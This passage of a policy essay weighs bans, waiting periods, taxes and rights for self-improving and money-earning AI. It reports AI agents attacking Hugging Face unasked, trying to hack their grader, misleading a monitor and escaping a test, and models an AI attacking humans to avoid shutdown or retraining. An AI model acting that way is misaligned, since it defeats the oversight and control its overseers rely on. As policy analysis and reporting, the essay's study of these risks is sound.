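### What the state laws forbid

By September 2026, legislators in 12 American states had introduced bills to rule out legal personhood for AI, and four of the bills had become law, according to AI Frontiers. Idaho came first, in 2022, though AI was a side issue there. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), an article in the Wake Forest Law Review, recounts that the sponsor warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI "shall not be granted personhood", along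 with animals, inanimate objects and the environment. Companies that already had personhood keep it. North Dakota followed in 2023 by excluding AI from its legal definition of a person.

Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to AI or recognising it. The definitions in the Utah Code (2026) include courts, the Legislature and rule-making bodies among those entities. They also count the rights and obligations of a company as legal personhood, so a Utah court couldn't treat an AI system as a kind of company either. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has challenged the law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

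Tennessee joined them in April 2026. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the state's senators had cut a longer bill down to one clarification that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but AI Frontiers did not count it among the enacted laws in September.

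None of the four laws bans AI systems from earning money. They deny AI systems legal personhood, which courts hadn't been granting anyway. A shop owner in Utah can let her AI agent choose how to spend the profit without breaking a personhood law. The Regulatory Review criticises the laws for having no expiry date and no provision for scientific review, so they will apply unchanged to much more advanced systems unless legislators amend them.

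The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Claggett sponsors, would go further and deny AI systems the legal capacity to own or control property, including financial accounts and digital assets. It would also void any appointment of an AI system as a company's director or manager. The bill had three committee hearings in October and November 2025, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page listed no later ones as of July.

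Even this bill would not ban AI systems from earning, since it assigns the assets a system generates or manages to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Its duty of oversight comes closer to limiting autonomous earning. Owners would have to maintain proper control over any system that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to guard against foreseeable risks could count as negligence. An Ohio owner who never checked what her shop agent did with its profits might therefore have to pay for the harm it caused, but she could still legally let it make money.

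## The case for limits and conditions instead of a ban

The Ohio bill would let AI systems keep earning money as long as a person or company is responsible for them. Some people who worry about self-improvement take a similar position and would let it continue, but more slowly and under inspection. Dario Amodei made the most detailed proposal of this kind on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies his proposed law would bind. Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, after the largest share offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

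### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called in September for companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI models were doing more and more of the work of building the next models, and in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The November essay proposes a law with five parts, most of which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes at length:

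1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it started to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
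3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent assessors would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety and security.

The second and fifth parts both let the government say no, but at different points. Under the second, officials would have to find an unacceptable risk. Under the fifth, once a company's model reached a threshold, the company would have to provide evidence that the model had specific safety properties, even if nobody had shown that it was about to do harm. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes this as a system of checkpoints.

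The speed limit deals with self-improvement directly. Amodei does not want to forbid AI companies from using models to filter data and speed up calculations, as they have for years, but he calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised". To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists likely narrow exceptions for work on alignment (making a model's goals match what people intend), security and safety.

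If the frontier model in the first running example finished training on 1 March, a 90-day wait would keep it away from its successor's training code until 30 May. In the meantime, the model could still serve customers or look for security holes in its developer's computers.

Anthropic says it will apply a shorter version to itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment that may get longer.

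### How much a waiting period would slow things down

One round of self-improvement takes the time needed to build a model plus however long that model must wait before it can help with the next round. If building takes *b* days and the wait is *w* days, 365 ÷ (*b* + *w*) rounds fit in a year. With a 90-day wait, that is about four rounds at most, even if building a model takes no time.

| Days to build a generation | Rounds a year with no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
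|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 365 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A 90-day wait slows fast research more than slow research. A company that needs six months to build a model would lose about a third of its pace, while one that could build a model in a day would drop from 365 models a year to four. This is the best feature of the proposal, since the wait is a relatively small burden while development is slow and has the most effect in the runaway case that people fear.

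Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, is less impressed by the likely delay. He modelled a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027, generously assuming that it applied to every small improvement. In his median result, the wait delayed AI that could do all AI research at the level of the best humans by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout, delayed these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The estimates depend on Lifland's own assumptions about how AI speeds up research, and he says they are highly uncertain, but they suggest that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay such AI by months rather than years.

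### What the limit leaves open

A waiting period limits the number of rounds of self-improvement in a year but not how much each round achieves. If each round doubled the speed of research, four rounds would make it 16 times faster. If each round increased the speed tenfold, a developer could make research 10,000 times faster in four rounds while complying with the law.

Engineers can also keep working on the next model during the wait, and so can older models that have already completed their 90-day wait. The cap of four applies only to a chain in which each model helps to build the next, so a company could still release twelve models a year by having older ones do the work.

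Amodei's rule would make only models with "significantly greater capabilities" wait, so a developer could release ten small upgrades, none of them significant by itself, and put each to work immediately. Regulators could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that had completed its wait. The exemption for safety work would be harder to police. Parekh reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models found many of them. A model allowed to look for faults in training software may well make the software faster too.

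### Slow down or stop?

Amodei argues against stopping AI development altogether because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they can't.

In his September essay, he also argues that extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, when people called for a pause. He thought the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviors directly, and he thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards and is moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin,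 2026).

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country and company. The answer matters because such a pause would remove the first of the three reasons against stopping.

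Supporters of a ban answer that slowing AI self-improvement does not stop it. Sanders said that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, according to Common Dreams (2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

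In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85. He calculates that if six more generations would bring AI beyond Anthropic's control, six waits of 14 days would delay that by only 84 days. Waits of 90 days would delay it by about 18 months, but only if, as he assumes, nothing useful to the next model happens during each wait.

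Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which is longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. He would resume research only if the talks failed, and then slowly.

The disagreement is largely about how long it takes to learn to check a model. If researchers need another year or two, as Amodei seems to think, limits that gave them that much time might be enough. If they need ten years, a company would learn little during each 90-day wait. Neither side has strong evidence for its estimate. But Amodei's argument for a wait is at least as good an argument for a longer one, and he leaves the agency free to impose it.

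### Whether to trust the proposer

Amodei has an obvious interest in the outcome. Hot Air argues that the law would hold back Anthropic's competitors and rely on auditors with close ties to the company. Amodei also won't adopt the 60-to-90-day wait alone, and Häggström considers that refusal indefensible for someone who believes the technology could be catastrophic. Amodei can answer that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose its position by waiting alone without slowing anyone else. That is a good reason to want a law, but a company that just wanted to avoid waiting would say the same thing.

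Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October, according to Common Dreams. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. The November essay asks for nearly the opposite, a federal minimum that states could exceed. Bullock suggests writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

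This doesn't show that a waiting period would fail, but it is a reason to judge Anthropic's intentions by how it acts when Congress considers a bill, more than by anything its chief executive writes.

### The regulator's discretion

Others worry more about the officials who would enforce the law than about Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the people who would hold a kill switch over it. He also expects large companies to shape the rules because they can afford lawyers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

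Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear the opposite, that regulators will approve too often because nobody knows how to tell reliably whether a model will be dangerous. Common Dreams quotes them as writing that the companies would then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but he would still rather leave those judgments to the government than to the companies. He also favours caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials can check such a cap by counting chips, without deciding whether a model is safe, but Amodei prefers blocking particular models.

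The waiting period has some of the same advantage, because it lasts 90 days whatever the regulator thinks of the company. But the agency still has discretion over which models must wait and, above all, whether to extend the period. If it could extend 90 days to three years, it could impose something close to a moratorium without a vote in Congress. Legislators could set a maximum, but then the agency couldn't respond if the maximum proved too short.

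### Conditions on earning

Reuven Avi-Yonah, a law professor at the University of Michigan, proposes taxing AI agents according to the harm they cause, which would also depend on somebody's judgment. He told Michigan Law that an agent should have a very limited legal personality, enough to open a bank account, and an instruction to make the balance as large as it lawfully can. The government or an independent nonprofit would score the agent's harm, and a worse score would mean a higher tax rate, giving the agent a reason to do less harm. Avi-Yonah wants to tax the agent rather than its owner because large technology companies are good at avoiding corporate tax and most of them also have income unrelated to AI. He thinks rules that list what AI may and may not do will always lag behind the technology.

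Suppose the tax is 20 per cent for a harmless agent and 60 per cent for a harmful one. The shop agent stands to gain $5,000 by selling untested heaters. If it expects to earn another $100,000 and the scorers find the heaters in its stock, the higher rate will cost it an extra $40,000, even if no heater catches fire. The tax can therefore discourage the risk beforehand, whereas a fine comes only after a fire. But like a fine, it would do little to deter an agent whose shop was about to fail, which was the case that worried Harari.

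The tax also does little about agents that earn enough to cover their running costs. At the 60 per cent rate, the shop agent would keep $1,200 of its $3,000 monthly surplus, enough to run for more than two further months. Avi-Yonah would let it have a bank account, which supporters of a ban want to deny it. State laws such as Utah's would prevent this unless legislators made an exception.

A harder problem is that an agent told to maximise its balance gains as much from hiding harm as from avoiding it. Amodei writes that in the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents tried to hack into the grader evaluating their performance. An agent whose tax rate depended on a score would have a similar incentive to tamper with the scoring. Avi-Yonah worries mainly about who sets the scores. He thinks setting them would give the federal tax authority too much power, and he would prefer an outside agency.

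*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring developers to design agents that are loyal to their principals only within the law and that refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious employee would. Earlier legal scholars had imagined translating a few rules into computer code. The paper argues that this is no longer necessary because language models can read and reason about laws as written. The law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, so an agent could be bound by the criminal law and still own nothing. O'Keefe and his colleagues think the requirement matters most in high-stakes settings, especially government, where an official might otherwise replace reluctant staff with machines that obey any order.

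If selling untested heaters were illegal, a law-following shop agent would refuse to stock them, even if it was unlikely to be caught and the shop was about to fail. That is an advantage over fines and taxes. But an agent can gain a lot of leverage legally, so a duty to follow the law would do nothing about gradual disempowerment. The duty also relies on engineers being able to build an agent that obeys the law when nobody is watching, and doing that reliably would solve much of the problem that makes people want a ban.

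The two approaches can work together. If the law forbade agents to pay for their own computers, a law-following agent would comply, while the authorities might have to catch an ordinary agent that broke the rule.

### Measuring first

The mildest proposals would develop the means to slow AI development without yet slowing it or putting conditions on it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A person could sign it without believing that the time had come to use those tools.

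Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, presented their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to the statement. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes three main provisions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would track how well AI systems can research and develop AI by themselves. Its evaluators could ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of how much work no human had reviewed. When the government tested a frontier model before release, it would have to test directly whether the model could do AI research unaided.

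The second provision would show how closely humans check a model's development, which no test of the finished model can. Suppose humans left 10 per cent of the changes to a successor's training code unread in January and 60 per cent in June. The model might do equally well in tests both times, but its engineers would have lost much of their control over the process. The bill would let officials see this happening but would not require anyone to act on it. The press release describes a power to request the figures as part of testing agreements between government and industry, which may not help with a company that makes no such agreement or fudges its estimates.

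Supporters of a ban could reasonably back this bill too, since it would show how close the companies were to the loop that a ban would forbid. They would object only if Congress measured progress toward the loop instead of deciding whether to ban it.

### What would favour a limit over a ban

Experiments could settle some of the disagreement. Developers could plant hidden flaws in some models, leave others alone, and give evaluators 90 days to say which were which. If evaluators caught nearly all the flaws, and kept catching them as models improved, a waiting period would be useful. If they caught only half, a company could wait 90 days and still let a flawed model build the next generation. It would also help to track when evaluators find serious faults in real models. A wait is probably long enough if these faults turn up in the first month, and too short if they keep turning up after the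 wait ends.

The case for a limit also depends on gains being steady enough that each round of checks prepares people for the next generation. Any rule that applies only between generations would fail if AI jumped in a single generation from a useful assistant to a system that people can't control. The monitoring bill's figures might give some warning if such a jump was likely.

Regulators would have to show that they can refuse to approve a model. If an agency blocked a profitable model and kept it blocked, that would answer much of Westover and Sheffield's objection, while approving every application would confirm it. To test limits on earning, researchers could run AI agents in simulated shops under Avi-Yonah's tax and see whether a higher rate made them sell safer heaters or hide the heaters from the scorers.

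## The case against any prohibition

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson oppose laws that deliberately slow AI down, as both a waiting period and a ban would. They and other opponents of prohibition argue that a ban would deprive people of the benefits of better AI, delay safety research, duplicate laws that already work, and leave AI development to China.

### The benefits people would lose

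A White House statement quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) credits frontier AI with helping Americans do what was "previously impossible" in science and medicine. The argument from these benefits is strongest for AI that improves AI, because a system that builds better models could help every field that uses them rather than a single field such as drug design.

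Suppose self-improving AI would lead to a treatment for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. If a ban delayed the treatment by two years, 200,000 more people would die. When Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in November, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI-powered research might save him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

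A broad ban would also stop work that has nothing to do with self-improvement. The Standard reported that the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune one while the pause lasted. A hospital might be able to keep using a model already on the market, but nobody could train it further to read a new kind of scan.

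Agents that trade could lower prices. Deven Desai, a law professor, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, expect them to cut costs and raise productivity if the industry's hopes come true. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025), they mention a company worth $1.8 billion whose chief executive used AI tools to set up its website, write its advertisements and answer its customers. Requiring a human to approve every step would eliminate much of the saving. If the shop agent places 200 orders a day and its owner needs three minutes to check each one, she will spend ten hours a day checking them.

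The best reply is that most of these benefits don't depend on what a narrow ban would forbid. A drug company can use a model to design molecules without letting the model build its successor. A shop's AI agent can find cheaper suppliers while the shop's owner keeps the profit, so a ban on autonomous earning would hardly affect prices.

Better AI also can't speed up everything. Conitzer quotes a concession in Anthropic's own essay on self-improvement that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, patients would still wait eight years for it even if an AI system designed it in an afternoon.

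A two-year delay still matters to people who are dying, though, because better AI might find treatments that people would never have found. That loss has to be weighed against the danger. If a year's delay caused a million deaths and losing control of AI would kill all eight billion people, the delay would be worth it as long as it cut the chance of losing control by more than 1 in 8,000. That is a small reduction to anyone who takes the danger seriously, but a ban would achieve it only if it made people safer, and its opponents have several reasons to think it wouldn't.

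### The safety research a ban might stop

If AI systems could help engineers learn to check a model's goals, barring those systems from AI research would prolong the ignorance that justifies the ban. Reason, a libertarian magazine, interprets the Sanders–Casar bill as outlawing any system that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, which would presumably include one that does only safety research.

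The most direct evidence that such systems are useful comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. The team gave AI agents ten known faults to repair in small language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours.

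Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, such as by copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one chip, and separate software scored the outcome. The five agents could see each other's results and build on them.

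The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed on three to five tests. It was a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together before taking a root, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on another would score zero. An ordinary average would give it one-third. The researchers threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents.

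For each of the ten faults, the agents' top method beat the original model on the hidden test. The improvements also held in models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. These ideas covered seven of the faults. On each of these, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, which took them 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people were paid $150.

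Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing its score. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and because scores vary by luck, the highest one tends to overstate how good the method is. The strongest researchers at frontier companies might also have done better than these volunteers. Chen and colleagues think the study supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

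Another trial came closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on this data scored 65 per cent in a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging, but Sonnet had been working to improve the score on that same audit.

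Supporters of a ban can answer that this research does not require AI to work unsupervised. People chose the faults and the tests, and they could have read every method before anyone used it on a real product. A law requiring human approval would allow such research, and a stricter law could exempt it.

The exception would be as hard to police as the one in Amodei's waiting period, since the same trial and error could raise a model's coding score. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these they resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that agents that pursue high scores more aggressively could tamper with the scoring. They also warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability, since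 dangerous behaviour may appear only in tasks that take days to run. If so, letting AI do both safety and capability research freely could widen the gap.

Conitzer doubts that people could ever hand over safety research completely. Building the system that took over would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right while understanding little about what came next. He calls relying on such a handover a "Hail Mary", though better than nothing if companies go ahead anyway. The experiment is a good reason to include a safety exception in any ban, but a much weaker reason to let models build their successors unchecked.

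### Whether existing law is enough

If an AI system does harm, a court can already look for the person or company behind it. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discount, the airline refused to honour it and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and rejected it, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

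Desai and Riedl agree with the tribunal. Like Brakel, they worry that companies will blame their software to avoid responsibility, so they want the companies to remain responsible for it. They also think an agent has less freedom online than people fear, because it has to go through services that other companies control. An agent that wants to make automated phone calls needs an account with a calling service, which will usually ask who is paying. The service can also limit how many requests the agent makes or block it.

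Courts can support these companies. In March 2026 a judge provisionally ordered Perplexity, an AI company, to stop sending its shopping agent to Amazon's website without disclosing it. The judge relied on an existing law against computer misuse. Similarly, if the shop agent sold untested heaters and one caught fire, the victim could sue the agent's owner and the payment company could close the account.

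Desai and Riedl don't think the present position is good enough. They want developers to train agents to be loyal to their users and avoid conflicts of interest, as the law requires of human agents. They write mostly about commerce, so their argument applies much better to a ban on earning than to a ban on self-improvement.

For frontier models, the Trump administration relies on companies' promises. It has ruled out mandatory licensing before release, and in June Trump signed an order offering companies a voluntary review instead, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project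 optimism and police yourselves."

Under the accord, each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and a board committee receives the reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies are supposed to meet regularly to agree on standards. The signatories say it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

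Companies can change voluntary rules in a week, while Congress might take years to repair a badly drafted ban. But none of the accord's four commitments limits how far a model may go in building its successor, so a company could honour all of them and still automate its research completely. If one company cut back on testing, nothing in the accord would stop the others from following.

Existing law has gaps even for ordinary agents. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the law of negligence and similar wrongs is designed for either a tool under somebody's control or a person who can answer for himself. An AI agent that makes its own decisions but counts as property fits neither description well. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that searching for the responsible person also fails when an agent has no known owner. The barriers that Desai and Riedl describe are mostly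 designed to catch people misusing agents, but nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July.

The bigger difficulty is that courts act after the harm. That works for a discount or a burnt kitchen, because the company can pay and the victim is around to sue. But if a company lost control of a system that then disabled hospitals across a country, the damage could be many times what the company was worth. The company might take the risk anyway, for the same reason as the shop agent with its untested heaters. Existing law therefore deals fairly well with many worries about agents and money, but poorly with the fear that people might permanently lose control of AI.

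### If one country stops and another doesn't

Trump opposes guardrails because he wants to win a race with China, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*. Johnson made the same argument in September, when he answered a CNN question about regulation by saying that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He also urged Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Johnson's opposition will count for less from January, since Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Casar hopes the new Congress will take up a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, according to Reason, though Trump could veto it.

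A ban could also push American work abroad. A model's weights are a file, and engineers in California can train it on computers in another country. Congress is considering a bill to stop Chinese companies from renting data centres abroad to use Nvidia's chips, according to UA.News' *Johnson says consensus forms on chip restrictions for China*. American companies could try renting data centres abroad to escape a ban. If they did, or if foreign rivals took their place, the world would face much the same danger and Washington would have less control over it.

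Moving abroad to avoid a ban is harder than it sounds, though, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips in one place, which few countries could supply quickly. Congress could also bar American companies from paying for banned work abroad, and bar anyone from selling the resulting models in the United States, so a company that moved would lose a very large market.

None of that would stop a Chinese company from using its own computers. But Johnson supports tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and if those limits can slow Chinese companies down, the United States has some room to slow down too. It's hard to argue both that the limits matter a great deal and that the United States can't delay by even a month.

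### A game between two rivals

Conitzer asks when it makes sense to start recursive self-improvement because a rival might. He imagines two players, such as companies or countries. A player that starts a project gains 1, and each project does expected damage *r* to each player. If *r* is 0.5, each player expects to lose half as much from a project as the one running it gains.

He looks at two extremes. In one, the risks add up, so two projects do twice as much damage as one. In the other, a second project adds no danger, perhaps because self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. He suspects the truth is somewhere in between. These are the payoffs to one of the players:

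| Who starts | If the risks add up | If a second project adds no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Only this player | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |
| Only the rival | −*r* | −*r* |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When the risks add up, starting adds 1 to a player's payoff and subtracts *r*, whatever the rival does. A player should therefore start if *r* is below 1 and hold back if it is above 1. If *r* is below 0.5, both players start and both end up better off than if neither had. If *r* is 0.25, for example, each ends up with 0.5.

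Between 0.5 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. At 0.75, both start and each gets −0.5, when each would have got 0 if neither had started. A promise to hold back wouldn't be stable, because a player that broke it while the other kept it would get 0.25 instead of 0. Above 1, restraint is stable without any promise. At 1.5, for example, a player that starts alone loses 0.5, so it has no reason to start even if it cares nothing about its rival.

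The result changes when a second project adds no danger. Once the rival has started, a player suffers the damage anyway and might as well collect the benefit. If *r* is above 1, there are two stable outcomes, one in which neither player starts and one in which both do. Each player holds back only as long as it expects the other to do the same.

Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. Neither would light one if she lived there alone, but if her neighbour's candle is going to burn the house down anyway, she may as well enjoy her own. He thinks they could get into this situation through habit, if they had always lit tiny candles and one day the shops sold only big ones. AI companies have likewise got used to everyone pushing ahead.

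If both governments expect to lose control of a self-improving system, *r* is probably well above 1, and neither has a reason to go first in either version of the game. If the risks add up, neither has a reason to follow. If they don't, a government would still follow its rival, but only because in the game it keeps the benefit of 1 after the disaster. A government that expects its own system to escape can hardly count on that benefit. Without it, the government would gain nothing by following and would still have to pay for the computers.

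Johnson could object that the game leaves out the harm of falling behind. Suppose a country loses a further 1 if its rival starts and it doesn't. Even when the two countries' risks add together, it will then follow its rival if *r* is below 2, but it won't start first unless *r* is below 1. If *r* is between 1 and 2, each country would start only because it expected the other to.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If Washington thinks *r* is 0.25 and Beijing thinks it is 1.5, Washington will start regardless of what Beijing does. Trump's position makes sense if the danger is that small, since a treaty would give up large benefits to avoid a minor risk. The argument from rivalry therefore can't settle whether to race, because it depends on how dangerous self-improvement is, which was the original dispute.

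### What a treaty would have to do

Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican on the House Intelligence Committee who lost re-election in November, shares Johnson's worry but draws the opposite conclusion. He told CBS on 29 November that the outcome would be obvious if American companies accepted guardrails and Chinese companies did not. He wants the United States to unite its allies and press its adversaries to comply, and he thinks China should want to join because uncontrolled AI threatens it too. Khanna's proposed treaty and Burnham's call for an international agreement on human control rest on much the same hope.

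Conitzer's game suggests that what such a treaty would need to do depends on *r*. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be tempted to cheat, so the treaty would need inspections that could catch cheating and heavy penalties for it. If both sides thought the danger was greater than the benefit, the treaty would mainly have to reassure each side that the other wasn't about to start. That is much easier, although each side would still want some way to check.

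*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies an American commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but two of the problems it describes would also affect a treaty on self-improvement. A country might keep its word while its rivals were equally strong, then break it once AI was about to make it dominant, because the damage to its reputation would then look trivial. Governments also change, so a sincere promise by one president may mean little under the next.

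They also give a reason to doubt that winning the race would make the United States safe. A rival that expected American AI to threaten its survival might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. It is very uncertain whether AI could ever give one country that much power, and they think this uncertainty helps, because a rival that isn't sure it faces such a threat needs less reassurance to hold off from attacking.

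Because so much depends on what each government believes about the danger, sharing evidence might do more good than exchanging promises. American investigators could show Chinese officials how the July agents got out of their test, and China could report incidents of its own. Both governments might conclude that they had underestimated the risk, which would make restraint in their own interest, or that they had overestimated it, which would weaken the case for a treaty.

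## The case for giving AI systems economic rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), an article in the Virginia Law Review, proposes that capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Unlike two governments that fear each other, which can sign a treaty, people and an AI system can't make any binding agreement, because the law treats the system as somebody's property. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue that this makes violent conflict between people and AI systems more likely. Their argument is based on human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether an AI system is conscious or can suffer.

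They write that a rule against building dangerous AI systems before engineers can make them safe "might be wise, if feasible". But they see many obstacles to such a rule, so they ask what the law should do if companies build these systems anyway. Their position therefore conflicts mainly with measures like the Ohio bill, which would keep AI systems from owning anything.

### Why each side would strike first

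Their model covers AI systems that have goals people don't share, can plan around what others will do, and have moderate power. Moderate power means that people can't reliably control the system, but it can't reliably defeat people either. Humans are one player and AI is the other, and each can attack or ignore its opponent. For humans, attacking includes switching the system off or retraining it. For the AI, it means permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals, since a half-defeated opponent could hit back. These are the payoffs, with the AI's first:

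| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. But if both attack, each gets 1,000, while peace would give each 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the middle range of Conitzer's game. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order follows from assuming that the winner takes whatever survives, that fighting destroys things, that two attacks destroy more than one, and that attacking is better than being attacked.

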